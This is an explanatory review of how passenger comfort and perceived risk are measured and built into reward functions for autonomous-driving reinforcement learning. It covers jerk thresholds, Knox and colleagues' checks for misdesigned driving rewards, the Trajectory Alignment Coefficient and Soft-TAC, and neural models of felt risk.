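The experiment shows that jerk is a poor guide to discomfort unless one also knows how long the movement lasts and how strong it gets. It doesn't show that passengers like abrupt braking. A car braking for a red light has to lose the same speed however sharply it starts to brake, so a sharper start doesn't bring the benefit it did in the experiment.

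Acceleration predicted comfort ratings better than jerk did. De Winkel's team fitted a linear model to each person's ratings, choosing predictors from peak acceleration, peak jerk, direction and the shape of the movement. These models explained a median of 75% of the variation. When the researchers replaced peak acceleration with average acceleration over the movement, the median fell to 57%.

### Thresholds and test drives

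Most of the thresholds designers could borrow are older. De Winkel and colleagues describe a 1976 survey of public transport in which Hoberock judged steady accelerations of about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s² probably acceptable and jerk above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable. They also describe Förstberg's (2000) study of sideways motion on Swedish trains, in which a fifth of passengers reported discomfort at a jerk of only 0.42 m/s³. When Förstberg filtered the same kind of signal differently, the threshold became 1.18 m/s³.

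A jerk threshold therefore means little unless we know how the jerk signal was filtered. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Autonomous Driving Based on Cooperative Vehicle Infrastructure System* adopts the limit of 2.94 m/s³ in a setting where jerk can reach 60 m/s³. Other papers use comfort limits of 1 m/s³ (*Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving*) or 1.5 m/s³ (the 2025 study of signalised intersections). The 1.5 figure comes from a 2000 paper by Treiber and colleagues, probably their model of traffic congestion, which is an odd source for a limit on passenger comfort.

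Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, collected ratings in a moving car. On a closed track in Germany, 36 people sat at the wheel of an automated Volkswagen Golf, with a safety driver beside them, while it slowed for curves, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. It braked in three ways:

| Profile | First jerk | Pause | Second jerk | Strongest braking |
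|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | 0.6 m/s³ | none | none | 1.0 m/s² |
| Two-Step V1 | 1.0 m/s³ | 2 s at 0.5 m/s² | 0.3 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s² |
| Two-Step V2 | 1.0 m/s³ | 2 s at 0.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s² |

The two-step versions imitate a professional chauffeur, who took his foot off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked gently. Participants rated all three profiles as comfortable. For the stop sign they seemed to prefer One-Step, but more of them named V1 their overall favourite and described it as gentle and calm.

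Horn's team also reviews earlier experiments, which consistently found that people prefer lower acceleration and jerk. Bellem and colleagues found that jerk mattered even more than acceleration. These findings appear to contradict the Delft result, but the earlier studies used whole driving manoeuvres, in which high jerk does not make the movement smaller.

### How the terms compare with the ratings

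The clearest mismatch is that all three terms omit acceleration. Suppose one car reaches 1 m/s² of braking at a jerk of 4 m/s³, and another reaches 3 m/s² at a jerk of 1 m/s³. With a reward term of −jerk²/3600 and ten steps per second, the total penalty as braking builds up is 0.011 for the first car and 0.008 for the second. The second car receives the smaller penalty even though it brakes three times as hard, at twice Hoberock's upper limit.

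Horn's profiles are a milder test. By the same calculation, the penalty for the onset is 0.0017 for One-Step, 0.0018 for V1 and 0.0031 for V2. V2 gets the largest penalty and the two more popular profiles get nearly equal ones, which is reasonable. But the penalties differ by at most about 0.001, far too little to influence an agent that loses 0.28 per step for following a little too far behind. Hu's penalty is zero for all three profiles because their jerk never exceeds 1 m/s³.

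A threshold of 2 m/s³ might be defensible as a limit on what passengers tolerate, but published thresholds vary so much that it is hard to justify a penalty that jumps from 0 to 0.1 at exactly that value. Squaring jerk penalizes one jerk of 4 m/s³ as much as sixteen of 1 m/s³, whereas the linear models fitted the Delft ratings fairly well.

*Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) bases the constant in its jerk penalty on comfort. Before weighting, the penalty is (jerk/2)², because the paper treats 2 m/s³ as the limit of comfortable jerk. For the same jerk, this is 900 times the penalty in the version that divides squared jerk by 3600. The limit, however, comes from a rule of thumb that a comfortable acceleration should take about a second to build up.

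### Motion sickness, surprise and differences between people

Motion sickness builds up over minutes, so it can't be detected from a single time step. It also depends on the frequency of the motion, and slow swaying is much more likely to cause it than rapid shaking.

A jerk penalty favors slow oscillations, which can cause motion sickness, over faster ones. Suppose a car in heavy traffic speeds up and slows down in a five-second cycle, with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s². Its jerk peaks at 1.3 m/s³, below Hu's threshold. With the same peak acceleration in a one-second cycle, jerk reaches 6.3 m/s³, and a squared penalty is 25 times as large per step. An agent trained with this penalty would choose the slow cycle, although half an hour of it could make a passenger sick.

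Passengers also cope better with movements they expect. A reward on jerk is the same whether the passenger saw the traffic light turn red or was reading a book. *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* criticises existing methods for leaving out vision, anticipation and the direction the passenger faces. But in Horn's experiment, a visual task made no difference to comfort, and distracted participants reported feeling weaker movements. The braking may have been too gentle for surprise to matter, since Festner had earlier found that distracted passengers were less comfortable when a car moved more abruptly.

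People also differ in how susceptible they are to motion sickness. Fifteen of Horn's 36 participants said reading or using a phone on a winding road made them feel sick within five minutes. In *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers*, comfort while a car sped up was related to this susceptibility as well as to acceleration and jerk. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* tries to capture each person's reaction by predicting comfort from how unsteady passengers' posture becomes. It uses data from 60 people who rode with a trained driver imitating an automated car.

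*Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* uses passengers' brain signals in the car's decisions but still uses average jerk to judge whether the ride became more comfortable.

None of these comfort terms measures perceived risk either. A car can close in smoothly on a lorry's bumper, with no noticeable jerk, and still frighten its passengers.

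### A controller that learned from simulated passengers

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, address both motion sickness and individual differences. Their controller plans ten seconds ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again, every quarter of a second. It looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, where the cost at each step is

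½ × (w₁ × speed cost + w₂ × sickness cost + w₃ × acceleration cost) + ½ × collision cost

The speed cost grows as the car's speed drops below 25 m/s. The acceleration cost is the squared acceleration relative to the car's limits, and there is no jerk term. The sickness cost comes from a model that accumulates the conflict between what passengers see and what their sense of balance registers. The model predicts sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and the cost rises steeply between 0.75 and 1.

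The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and represent the passenger's preferences. The controller learns them by comparing pairs of one-minute drives with a Bradley–Terry-style formula. In each pair, the drive with the higher average emotion score counts as the one the passenger prefers. A real car would have to infer that score by monitoring the passenger.

In the experiments, formulas generated these scores. "Alice's" score depends only on speed. "Bob" gains a point for each metre per second but loses 2 points per m/s² of acceleration or braking, 3 per m/s² of sideways acceleration, and 4 per point of sickness. "Zoey's" score rewards speed until her sickness reaches 1, when it falls from at most 1 to −1,000 or below. Mo and colleagues tested each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness, and trained on 256 drives for each of the nine cases.

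The learned weights produced a higher average emotion score than equal weights in seven of the nine cases. Some gains were tiny, such as Bob's rise from 15.43 to 15.49 at low susceptibility, and each average covers only four test drives. The test scores also came from the passengers' own formulas, much as the simulated occupants who overrode the air conditioning followed a formula.

Alice is highly susceptible to motion sickness, and learning raised her average sickness from 0.55 to 1.14 and more than doubled the acceleration she experienced. Mo and colleagues count this as an improvement because the car went faster and Alice's formula does not include how she feels. Such a formula can hide a problem that a real passenger who gets carsick easily would probably complain about.

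The controller failed Zoey, who is highly susceptible to sickness. In one of her four test drives, sickness stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds, and her average over the four drives fell from 0.75 to −33.25. Mo and colleagues explain that a weighted sum of smooth costs cannot guarantee that a passenger stays below a threshold. The same would apply to someone who tolerates a lot of braking but can't bear nausea. A hard limit on predicted sickness would suit that person better, if the prediction is accurate.

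The learned weights are also hard to interpret. Bob is highly susceptible to sickness and his formula penalises it heavily, yet his learned weight on it was only 0.03. Acceleration contributes to sickness, so several sets of weights can explain the same choices. When the researchers removed either sickness or acceleration from the learned costs, each reduced version scored best in four cases and the full version in only one.

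Mo and colleagues assume that the controller already knows each passenger's susceptibility and where the passenger will look, that it can measure emotion throughout the drive, and that preferences stay the same. They plan to gather feedback from people and to study uncertainty in the sickness estimates.

The full controller had no collisions, but its emergency routines sometimes broke the limits on the car's motion. The largest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit and stronger than gravity. By Bob's formula, a quarter of a second at that level would take about 0.15 off the average score for a one-minute drive, which would otherwise be roughly 15.

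## Driving rewards tested against the order people put drives in

A comfort term affects a car's driving only through the total return, where it is weighed against progress, crashes and everything else the designer scores, so testing the term alone is not enough. A fuller test calculates the return of each of several whole drives and checks whether ranking the drives by return gives the same order people would.

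Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this one of eight checks on reward functions:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result |
| Order of drives | People agree that one drive is better, but it has the lower return |
| Risk tolerance | The returns justify more risk than people accept |
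| Loopholes | A trained agent keeps misbehaving in a way that raises its return |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the return |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well |
| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out, say, the discount factor or what ends an episode |

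Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They reconstructed the reward function in detail for ten of these, mostly by writing to the researchers.

### Rewarding a style of driving

At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Some designers rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping to the middle of its lane, and others penalised it for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues object that these are guesses about how to drive well, and that it's easy to think of situations where they are wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team that trained cars for a racing game admitted that its cars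 took poor lines partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

There is a safe form of shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless episode, all the potentials cancel except the first, so every drive from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount and the order of the drives stays the same. A similar cancellation was a defect in Soualhi's robot reward, but here it is the purpose, because a training aid should not change which drive counts as best. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the real reward or gave a reason to think it safe.

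Comfort terms are hard to classify in this scheme. Jianyu Chen and colleagues (2019) penalised the square of the steering angle. Knox and colleagues count this as shaping, because it encourages the car to steer straight, while Abouelazm and colleagues list the same penalty as a comfort term. If passengers dislike sharp steering, the penalty should stay in the reward. If it only stops the car from weaving early in training, the designer should remove it later. The formula is the same in both cases, so deciding between them requires evidence from passengers.

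### A crash halfway or a parked car

To test whether reward functions rank drives as people do, Knox and colleagues compared two drives. In the first, the car does everything right until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the second, in which the car never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

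Two of these seven rewards show how this happens. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. It subtracts just over 2 points for a crash that wrecks the car and throws it out of its lane, so just over two more metres of driving make up for the crash. Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) gave up to 1 point for every tenth of a second at the right speed and took off 1 point for a crash, so a tenth of a second of good driving could make up for it.

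The two rewards that passed were those of Isele and colleagues (2018), for turning at junctions, and LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving slowly through crowds.

| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For LeTS-Drive's crash, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the car's speed. The figure above follows the full formula, and it also fits the paper's later results.)

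One of the seven failures is the reward for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to the standards of real roads. Six of the other eight rewards also fail.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can put these two drives in the right order and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. They call this the indifference point, p:

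return if parked = p × (return if the car arrives) + (1 − p) × (return if it crashes)

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, takes off 100 for a crash, and gives 0 for staying parked. A successful 10 km trip earns 10 points. A trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. The equation is then 0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p = 95/105, or about 0.905. At that point there are 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The car covers 95 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the failed one, so the reward tolerates one crash per 100 km. In general,

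kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

For a reward this simple, the break-even distance per crash is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, whatever the length of the trip. At a reward of 1 per kilometre, a designer who would accept at most one crash in 500,000 km would need a penalty of 500,000.

Isele's reward favours driving over parking unless the car crashes more than once every 110 metres. For LeTS-Drive's, the strictest of the nine rewards, the threshold is one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk. Even LeTS-Drive's threshold is about 2,000 times the rate they estimated.

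The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes that the police recorded, and LeTS-Drive's car moves at about 5 km/h, so its collisions would mostly be less severe. The results also depend on the return assigned to a parked car. LeTS-Drive's reward subtracts 1 point for each second of waiting, and Knox and colleagues let the parked car wait for the full two minutes. If they had given it a return of 0, as they did for a motorway reward, parking would have scored higher than even a perfect trip, and the reward would have had the opposite fault of giving the car no reason to drive.

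These returns were also calculated without discounting, though nearly all the papers used it. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only 5% of its penalty, so at the start of a drive the trained agents had even less reason to avoid one than these returns suggest.

### Crash penalties and the car that never sets off

The obvious objection is that a realistic crash penalty would stop an agent from learning, so designers had a good reason to keep penalties low. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, as before, and crashes once per kilometre while untrained, driving raises its score only if the crash penalty is below 1 point. With a penalty of 500,000 points, the car scores best by staying parked, so it gets no practice.

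Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think the final reward should be lenient because of it. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, perhaps one trained another way. The designer can also set the true penalty first, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the car improves. When the car crashes once per 1,000 km, any penalty below 1,000 still leaves driving worthwhile. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the temporary leniency no longer affects which policy is best.

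They also point out that a fixed low penalty solves the problem only early in training. A penalty that suits a car crashing every kilometre is far too weak for one that crashes every 10,000 km.

The reply is a convincing argument about what the reward should contain, but training might still fail in practice. Knox and colleagues did not train an agent this way, and they list such a demonstration as future work.

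### Passenger experience as a missing attribute

Knox and colleagues use passenger experience as their example of a missing attribute. A reward for progress that leaves out this experience may produce hard acceleration and high jerk. They also describe a subtler case, in which a driver brakes later than the passenger would like. The passenger is frightened because, for a moment, they don't know whether the driver has seen the hazard. The stop turns out to be safe, so a reward based on collisions doesn't penalize the late braking.

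LeTS-Drive's reward function is the only one of the ten in the paper's appendix with a term that its designers intended for smoothness. It subtracts 0.1 whenever the car speeds up or slows down, no matter how sharply. A tenth of a second of delay carries the same penalty, so the car should brake for one extra step if that saves it more than a tenth of a second. Passengers don't seem to have been consulted about this tradeoff. On an average successful trip, the smoothness penalties add up to 1.8 points out of 31.

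Knox and colleagues do not offer a finished measure of passenger experience. They consider asking passengers to rate each ride after it ends, but note that self-reports are biased and constant surveys would be a nuisance. They suggest that observing whether people choose the same service again may be more useful. That would be a weak signal for training, since a passenger who never returns doesn't reveal which of the car's thousands of actions put them off.

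Even an attribute that looks easy to reward, such as progress, can be measured badly. If a reward measures progress as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues much prefer the second taxi.

After choosing the attributes, a designer still has to weight them. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, using what people would pay for it. American transport officials already do this for the risk of death, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The method at least requires the designer to ask passengers about their preferences. In an invented example, if they would pay $1 to avoid an abrupt stop and 20 cents to arrive a minute earlier, the reward function should penalize an abrupt stop as much as five minutes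 of delay.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights until the car drove well.

Tuning a reward by testing candidates may produce weights that suit only one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Designers probably test each candidate briefly and then train for longer on the one they choose, which gives the agent more time to find behaviour that the short tests missed. The method also favours the algorithm used during tuning, which makes later comparisons between algorithms unfair.

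Knox and colleagues allow two exceptions. A designer may tune shaping freely if it is separate from the true reward, and may change the true reward if they have learned something about what they want from watching an agent. For example, a designer who sees a car brake late and realises that this would frighten a passenger has a good reason to add a term to the reward, but a car that won't leave its parking space is not a good reason to halve the crash penalty.

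Trial and error may also explain why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes, such as one that lets a car collect reward for progress by driving in circles. The designers would have noticed that behavior and changed the reward. They would be less likely to notice that a car is slightly unpleasant to ride in, especially in a simulator.

### Later driving rewards

In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a framework for validating driving rewards and found only the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply. They argue that traffic is too complex for anyone to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesirable behaviour, and they propose starting from software that searches automatically for dangerous scenarios. Their review covers rewards published up to 2023, but it sorts the reward terms by purpose and does not calculate returns for crashed and parked cars, so it does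 not update the figure of seven out of nine.

The review shows that one of the faults, leaving comfort out of the reward, persisted. At least two of the nine papers with this fault, CARLA's and Isele's, were already in the earlier sample, but several others appeared in 2022 or 2023.

Their point about difficulty applies more to loopholes than to the order of drives. Anyone with the formula can work out the returns of a crashed car and a parked one in a few minutes. Knowing which other drives to compare is harder.

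### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single pair of drives can expose a bad reward, but it can't show which of two imperfect rewards is better. For that, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of drives, or says which is better in some of the possible pairs. The reward function's returns then give an order for the same pairs, and the coefficient measures how well the two agree:

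coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation. P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are identical.

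Suppose that out of ten pairs, 7 are agreements, 2 are disagreements, and 1 is a pair where the person has a preference but the reward gives equal returns. Then P + Q + X = 10 and P + Q + Y = 9, so the coefficient is 5/√90, or about 0.53. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a reward of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, higher than the parked car's, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward puts this pair in the wrong order and the other five in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

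The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so in that example it would also be 0.67 if the reward's only mistake were swapping two good drives that differed by a second. A designer should look at which pairs the reward got wrong before relying on the coefficient.

Because the coefficient uses only the order of the drives, harmless changes to the reward don't affect it. It stays the same if a designer doubles every reward. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, provided that the drives in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. Two rewards with the same best policy therefore don't get different scores just because one includes this kind of shaping.

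### Which drives and whose ranking

The coefficient covers only the drives people have compared. If the car brakes early in all of them, the ranking contains no information about late braking, and a reward that ignores late braking can still score 1. Training on that reward may then lead the car to brake late because doing so saves time. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing drives that differ in kind, for example by recording agents partly trained on different rewards. In their own test, coefficients based on 12 well-chosen episodes correlated highly with those based on 1,200. However, that test used a simulated world of 16 squares, and a car can behave badly in many more ways on a road.

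The score also reflects only the people who did the ranking. If one passenger ranks three drives from fastest to slowest and another ranks them in the opposite order, a reward that scores 1 against the first ranking scores −1 against the second. A designer can combine the rankings, but a nervous minority may then have little influence on the result. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work. Large collections of human comparisons between drives can cover a wider range of drives and people, but a high score still doesn't measure behaviour outside the collection.

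### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people who design rewards. Their 11 participants had some experience with reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid game in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. Each participant did this in three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

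| Information given | Chose the better reward | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

The better reward was the one that produced agents that went hungry less. Given only the formulas, more than half of the participants, who work with reward functions professionally or for research, did no better than chance at identifying it.

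However, the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the time each agent spent without hunger, not from a person's judgment, and then used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The ranking therefore had none of the mistakes or mixed feelings that a real passenger would bring. The experiment shows that people choose better when they have a summary of a perfect ranking. The timings also leave out the work of making the ranking.

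### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), participants set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The reward has eight terms, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing in each, and the participants reviewed 15 of these pairs. They then adjusted the eight weights as often as they liked. All 11 participants could see the returns their weights gave the clips, but only six saw the coefficient.

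The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward. When participants had seen the coefficient, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% when they had not. The difference is barely statistically significant. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload (2.81 against 4.07), although they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 in the other group.

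The individual results are more informative than the averages:

| Coefficient (group that saw it) | Landed on the pad | Coefficient (group that did not) | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.76 | 100% | 0.64 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0.61 | 0% |
| 0.73 | 17% | 0.41 | 0% |
| 0.62 | 100% | 0.24 | 0% |
| 0.42 | 0% | | |

Across all 11 rewards, the rank correlation between the coefficient and successful landings is about 0.65, a figure the paper doesn't report but which follows from its table. Rewards with higher coefficients therefore tended to lead to more successful landings, but one that scored 0.68 led to none, and one that scored 0.62 led to a successful landing every time.

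This can happen in at least two ways. The agent may find behaviour that appears in none of the clips and earns more than landing. Or the reward may put the clips in a sensible order but be hard to learn from. The participant with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so an agent that had never landed got no signal that it was getting closer. The coefficient can't detect this second problem because it measures what the reward favours, not how easily an agent can learn from it.

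### Learning the weights from comparisons

Since tuning by hand remained slow, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer choose the weights. The coefficient itself is awkward for this, because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays flat in between. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α × D)

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first episode and −1 if they preferred the second, and D is the first episode's return minus the second's. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, each pair contributes nearly 1 or −1, and the average approaches the original coefficient if there are no ties.

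Soft-TAC responds much less to badly misjudged pairs than the usual method, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the person preferred one episode but the reward puts it 5 points behind the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is 0.99 in magnitude, close to the maximum of 1. Under Soft-TAC with α = 1, it is about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no effect on the learned reward.

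Muslimani and colleagues see this as an advantage, because such a pair may be a labelling mistake. It may also be the honest judgement of someone who cares about something the reward's terms don't include. Muslimani and colleagues mention such hidden context as another reason a pair may be impossible to fit. A frightened passenger's answers about comfort could look just like errors, and the filter that removed dissenting raters from the robot navigation scores could have a similar problem.

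In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time and those trained on Bradley–Terry rewards 50%, but the difference was not significant. Agents trained on the game's own reward landed there 100% of the time. The researchers also used human ratings of two simulated robots, a hopping leg and a reaching arm, with six or seven people rating each. For the leg, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards scored an average of 1,011 and those trained on Bradley–Terry rewards 991, while agents trained on the true reward scored 2,540. Part of that gap may come from raters who valued something other than the official score.

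The driving experiments used *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. To teach an agent to drive fast, the researchers compared recorded laps by time, without human judgement. The weight on progress along the track was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with Bradley–Terry. The resulting agents averaged 271 and 278 seconds per lap, respectively.

Experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them in small groups from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The method learned two weights from these comparisons, one for overtaking and one for collisions. The timid version of the Soft-TAC reward gave nothing for overtaking and raised the collision weight from the game's default of 0.5 to 2.4. Its agents collided less, left the track less often and finished further back than agents trained on the default reward. They differed in the same ways from agents trained on the Bradley–Terry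 reward, but those differences were not quite statistically significant.

The experts judged how aggressive the driving looked, not which car they would rather ride in. A nervous passenger might well choose the timid car. Only the weights on overtaking and collisions could change, so if the experts had objected to late braking, the learned reward could have reflected that only as a dislike of overtaking or collisions.

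## Models of the danger people feel

A reward based on collisions does not penalise events that frighten passengers without causing a crash, such as late braking. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict perceived risk at each moment from how the car and surrounding traffic move. A designer could use such a prediction directly in a reward function if it matches what passengers feel.

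*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched videos of simulated motorway drives and imagined using the automated car. The videos showed 105 events of four kinds: the vehicle ahead brakes hard, another vehicle merges in front and then brakes hard, a vehicle moves over from the next lane, or the automated car itself merges into dense traffic. Participants watched each event as a series of six-second clips and, after each clip, rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

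### From clip ratings to a curve

A rating of 7 tells us how bad the worst moment of a clip was, but not when it came or how long the fear lasted. He and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that felt risk rises quickly after a trigger, such as the other car braking, and then fades slowly. With one trigger, the model is

felt risk at time t = baseline + w × k(t − τ)

τ is the moment of the trigger, which they read from the simulation script. The function k is the standard shape, proportional to t^(α−1) e^(−t/β) and scaled to peak at 1. In some cases they blend two such shapes, one for the rise and one for the fall. They fit the strength w so that the curve's peak in each clip is close to the rating. The constants come from an earlier simulator study, in which 25 people squeezed a handset harder the more risk they felt.

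In an invented example, α is 2 and β is 1 second, so the curve peaks one second after the trigger. The car ahead brakes two seconds into a clip, the baseline is 1, and the participant rates the clip 7, so w is 6. The curve reaches 7 at three seconds and falls to 3.4 at five seconds and 2.2 when the next clip begins. If the participant rates that clip 4, fitting that rating requires a slower decline or a higher baseline.

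He and colleagues discarded a person's ratings of an event if their correlation with the average pattern was below 0.3. Each of the 2,164 participants had 84 clips to rate, and about 22% of those ratings are missing from the final set. Some of the people whose ratings were discarded probably weren't paying attention. But someone who found every clip equally frightening would have a flat pattern and could fail the same test, much like the dissenting raters of robot navigation. This matters for anyone who wants to protect nervous passengers, because the filter may have removed their ratings.

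### Handsets, pupils and heartbeats

Participants in the simulator study rated risk continuously, so He and colleagues could also use their ratings to check the method. They took nine events that they had not used to set the standard shape and cut each 18-second recording into three clips. They kept the highest rating from each clip and the first and last ratings of the recording, then tried to reconstruct the whole curve from those five numbers. The typical error was 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, and the mean rank correlation with the real ratings was 0.72.

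That is a good result for so little information. However, all nine events involved a vehicle merging and then braking, and the shape was derived and tested in the same simulator study. A low error can also be misleading. In one event the reconstruction was off by only 0.27 points but did not correlate significantly with the ratings, because the ratings hardly changed and almost any flat line would have come close.

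The bodily signals from the simulator matched the inferred risk better in timing than in size. Pupil size ran 0.4 seconds ahead of the inferred risk, and heart rate trailed it by 2.5 seconds. With the best time shift for each event, the median correlation between pupil size and risk was 0.79, although the match was significant in only four of the nine events. Events with higher peak risk tended to have a larger peak in pupil size (a correlation of 0.47) but a smaller one in heart rate (−0.35), though neither correlation is significant with only nine events. An agent rewarded for keeping a person's heart rate low would therefore get its feedback seconds late, and perhaps with the wrong sign.

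### Predicting the curve from the car's motion

Passengers can't keep giving a rating every six seconds, so He and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the curve from 36 measurable quantities, including speed, the gap to other vehicles and the braking needed to avoid a crash. On events left out of training, they compared the network with two physics-based models whose constants they had refitted to the same training events. One, potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), scores how hard it would be to avoid a collision. The other, the driving risk field (DRF), represents risk as a field over the space around the car.

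| Model | Average error on unseen events (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.51 |
| PCAD | 1.62 |
| DRF | 2.12 |

The network clearly does better than the two physics models, but the task favors it. All three models had to match the inferred curve rather than the raw clip ratings, and that curve assumes a slow decline. The network could learn the decline from examples, helped by inputs that average the last five seconds. The physics models often spiked or faded at the wrong time. Comparing all three with the raw ratings would show how much of the network's advantage comes from the curve's assumed shape.

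He and colleagues also measured how much each input influenced the network's predictions. At medium risk, signs of an immediate conflict, such as closing speed and required braking, accounted for 58% of the influence while felt risk was rising and about 43% while it was steady. As risk fell, spacing and the car's own speed had more influence. If passengers react in the same way, no formula with fixed weights can match them throughout a manoeuvre. But these percentages describe the network, and He and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence about the brain.

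### Peaks and sums

Two clips from the dataset have almost the same peak felt risk, 5.4 and 5.1, but different averages. In the first, the car follows another too closely throughout, and the average is also 5.4. In the second, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the average is 2.8.

People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman described this tendency as duration neglect in 1993. He et al. say their ratings are consistent with duration neglect, but the ratings can't test it because participants were told to rate the worst moment.

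A return, by contrast, adds up every step. He and colleagues don't discuss returns, so the following is an inference from their work and not one of their findings. Suppose that one ten-second drive contains a fright, with a felt risk of 8 for one second and 1 for the other nine. Another drive is tense throughout, with a steady 3. A designer could turn these numbers into a penalty in several ways:

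| Penalty | Drive with a fright | Tense drive | Favoured drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of felt risk | 17 | 30 | Fright |
| Sum of squares | 73 | 90 | Fright |
| Sum of cubes | 521 | 270 | Tense |
| Highest value | 8 | 3 | Tense |

An agent trained on the plain sum of the risk would choose the drive with the frightening moment, even though a passenger who judges a ride by its worst second would prefer the other. Squaring the risk is the usual way to make large values count for more, but it isn't enough here.

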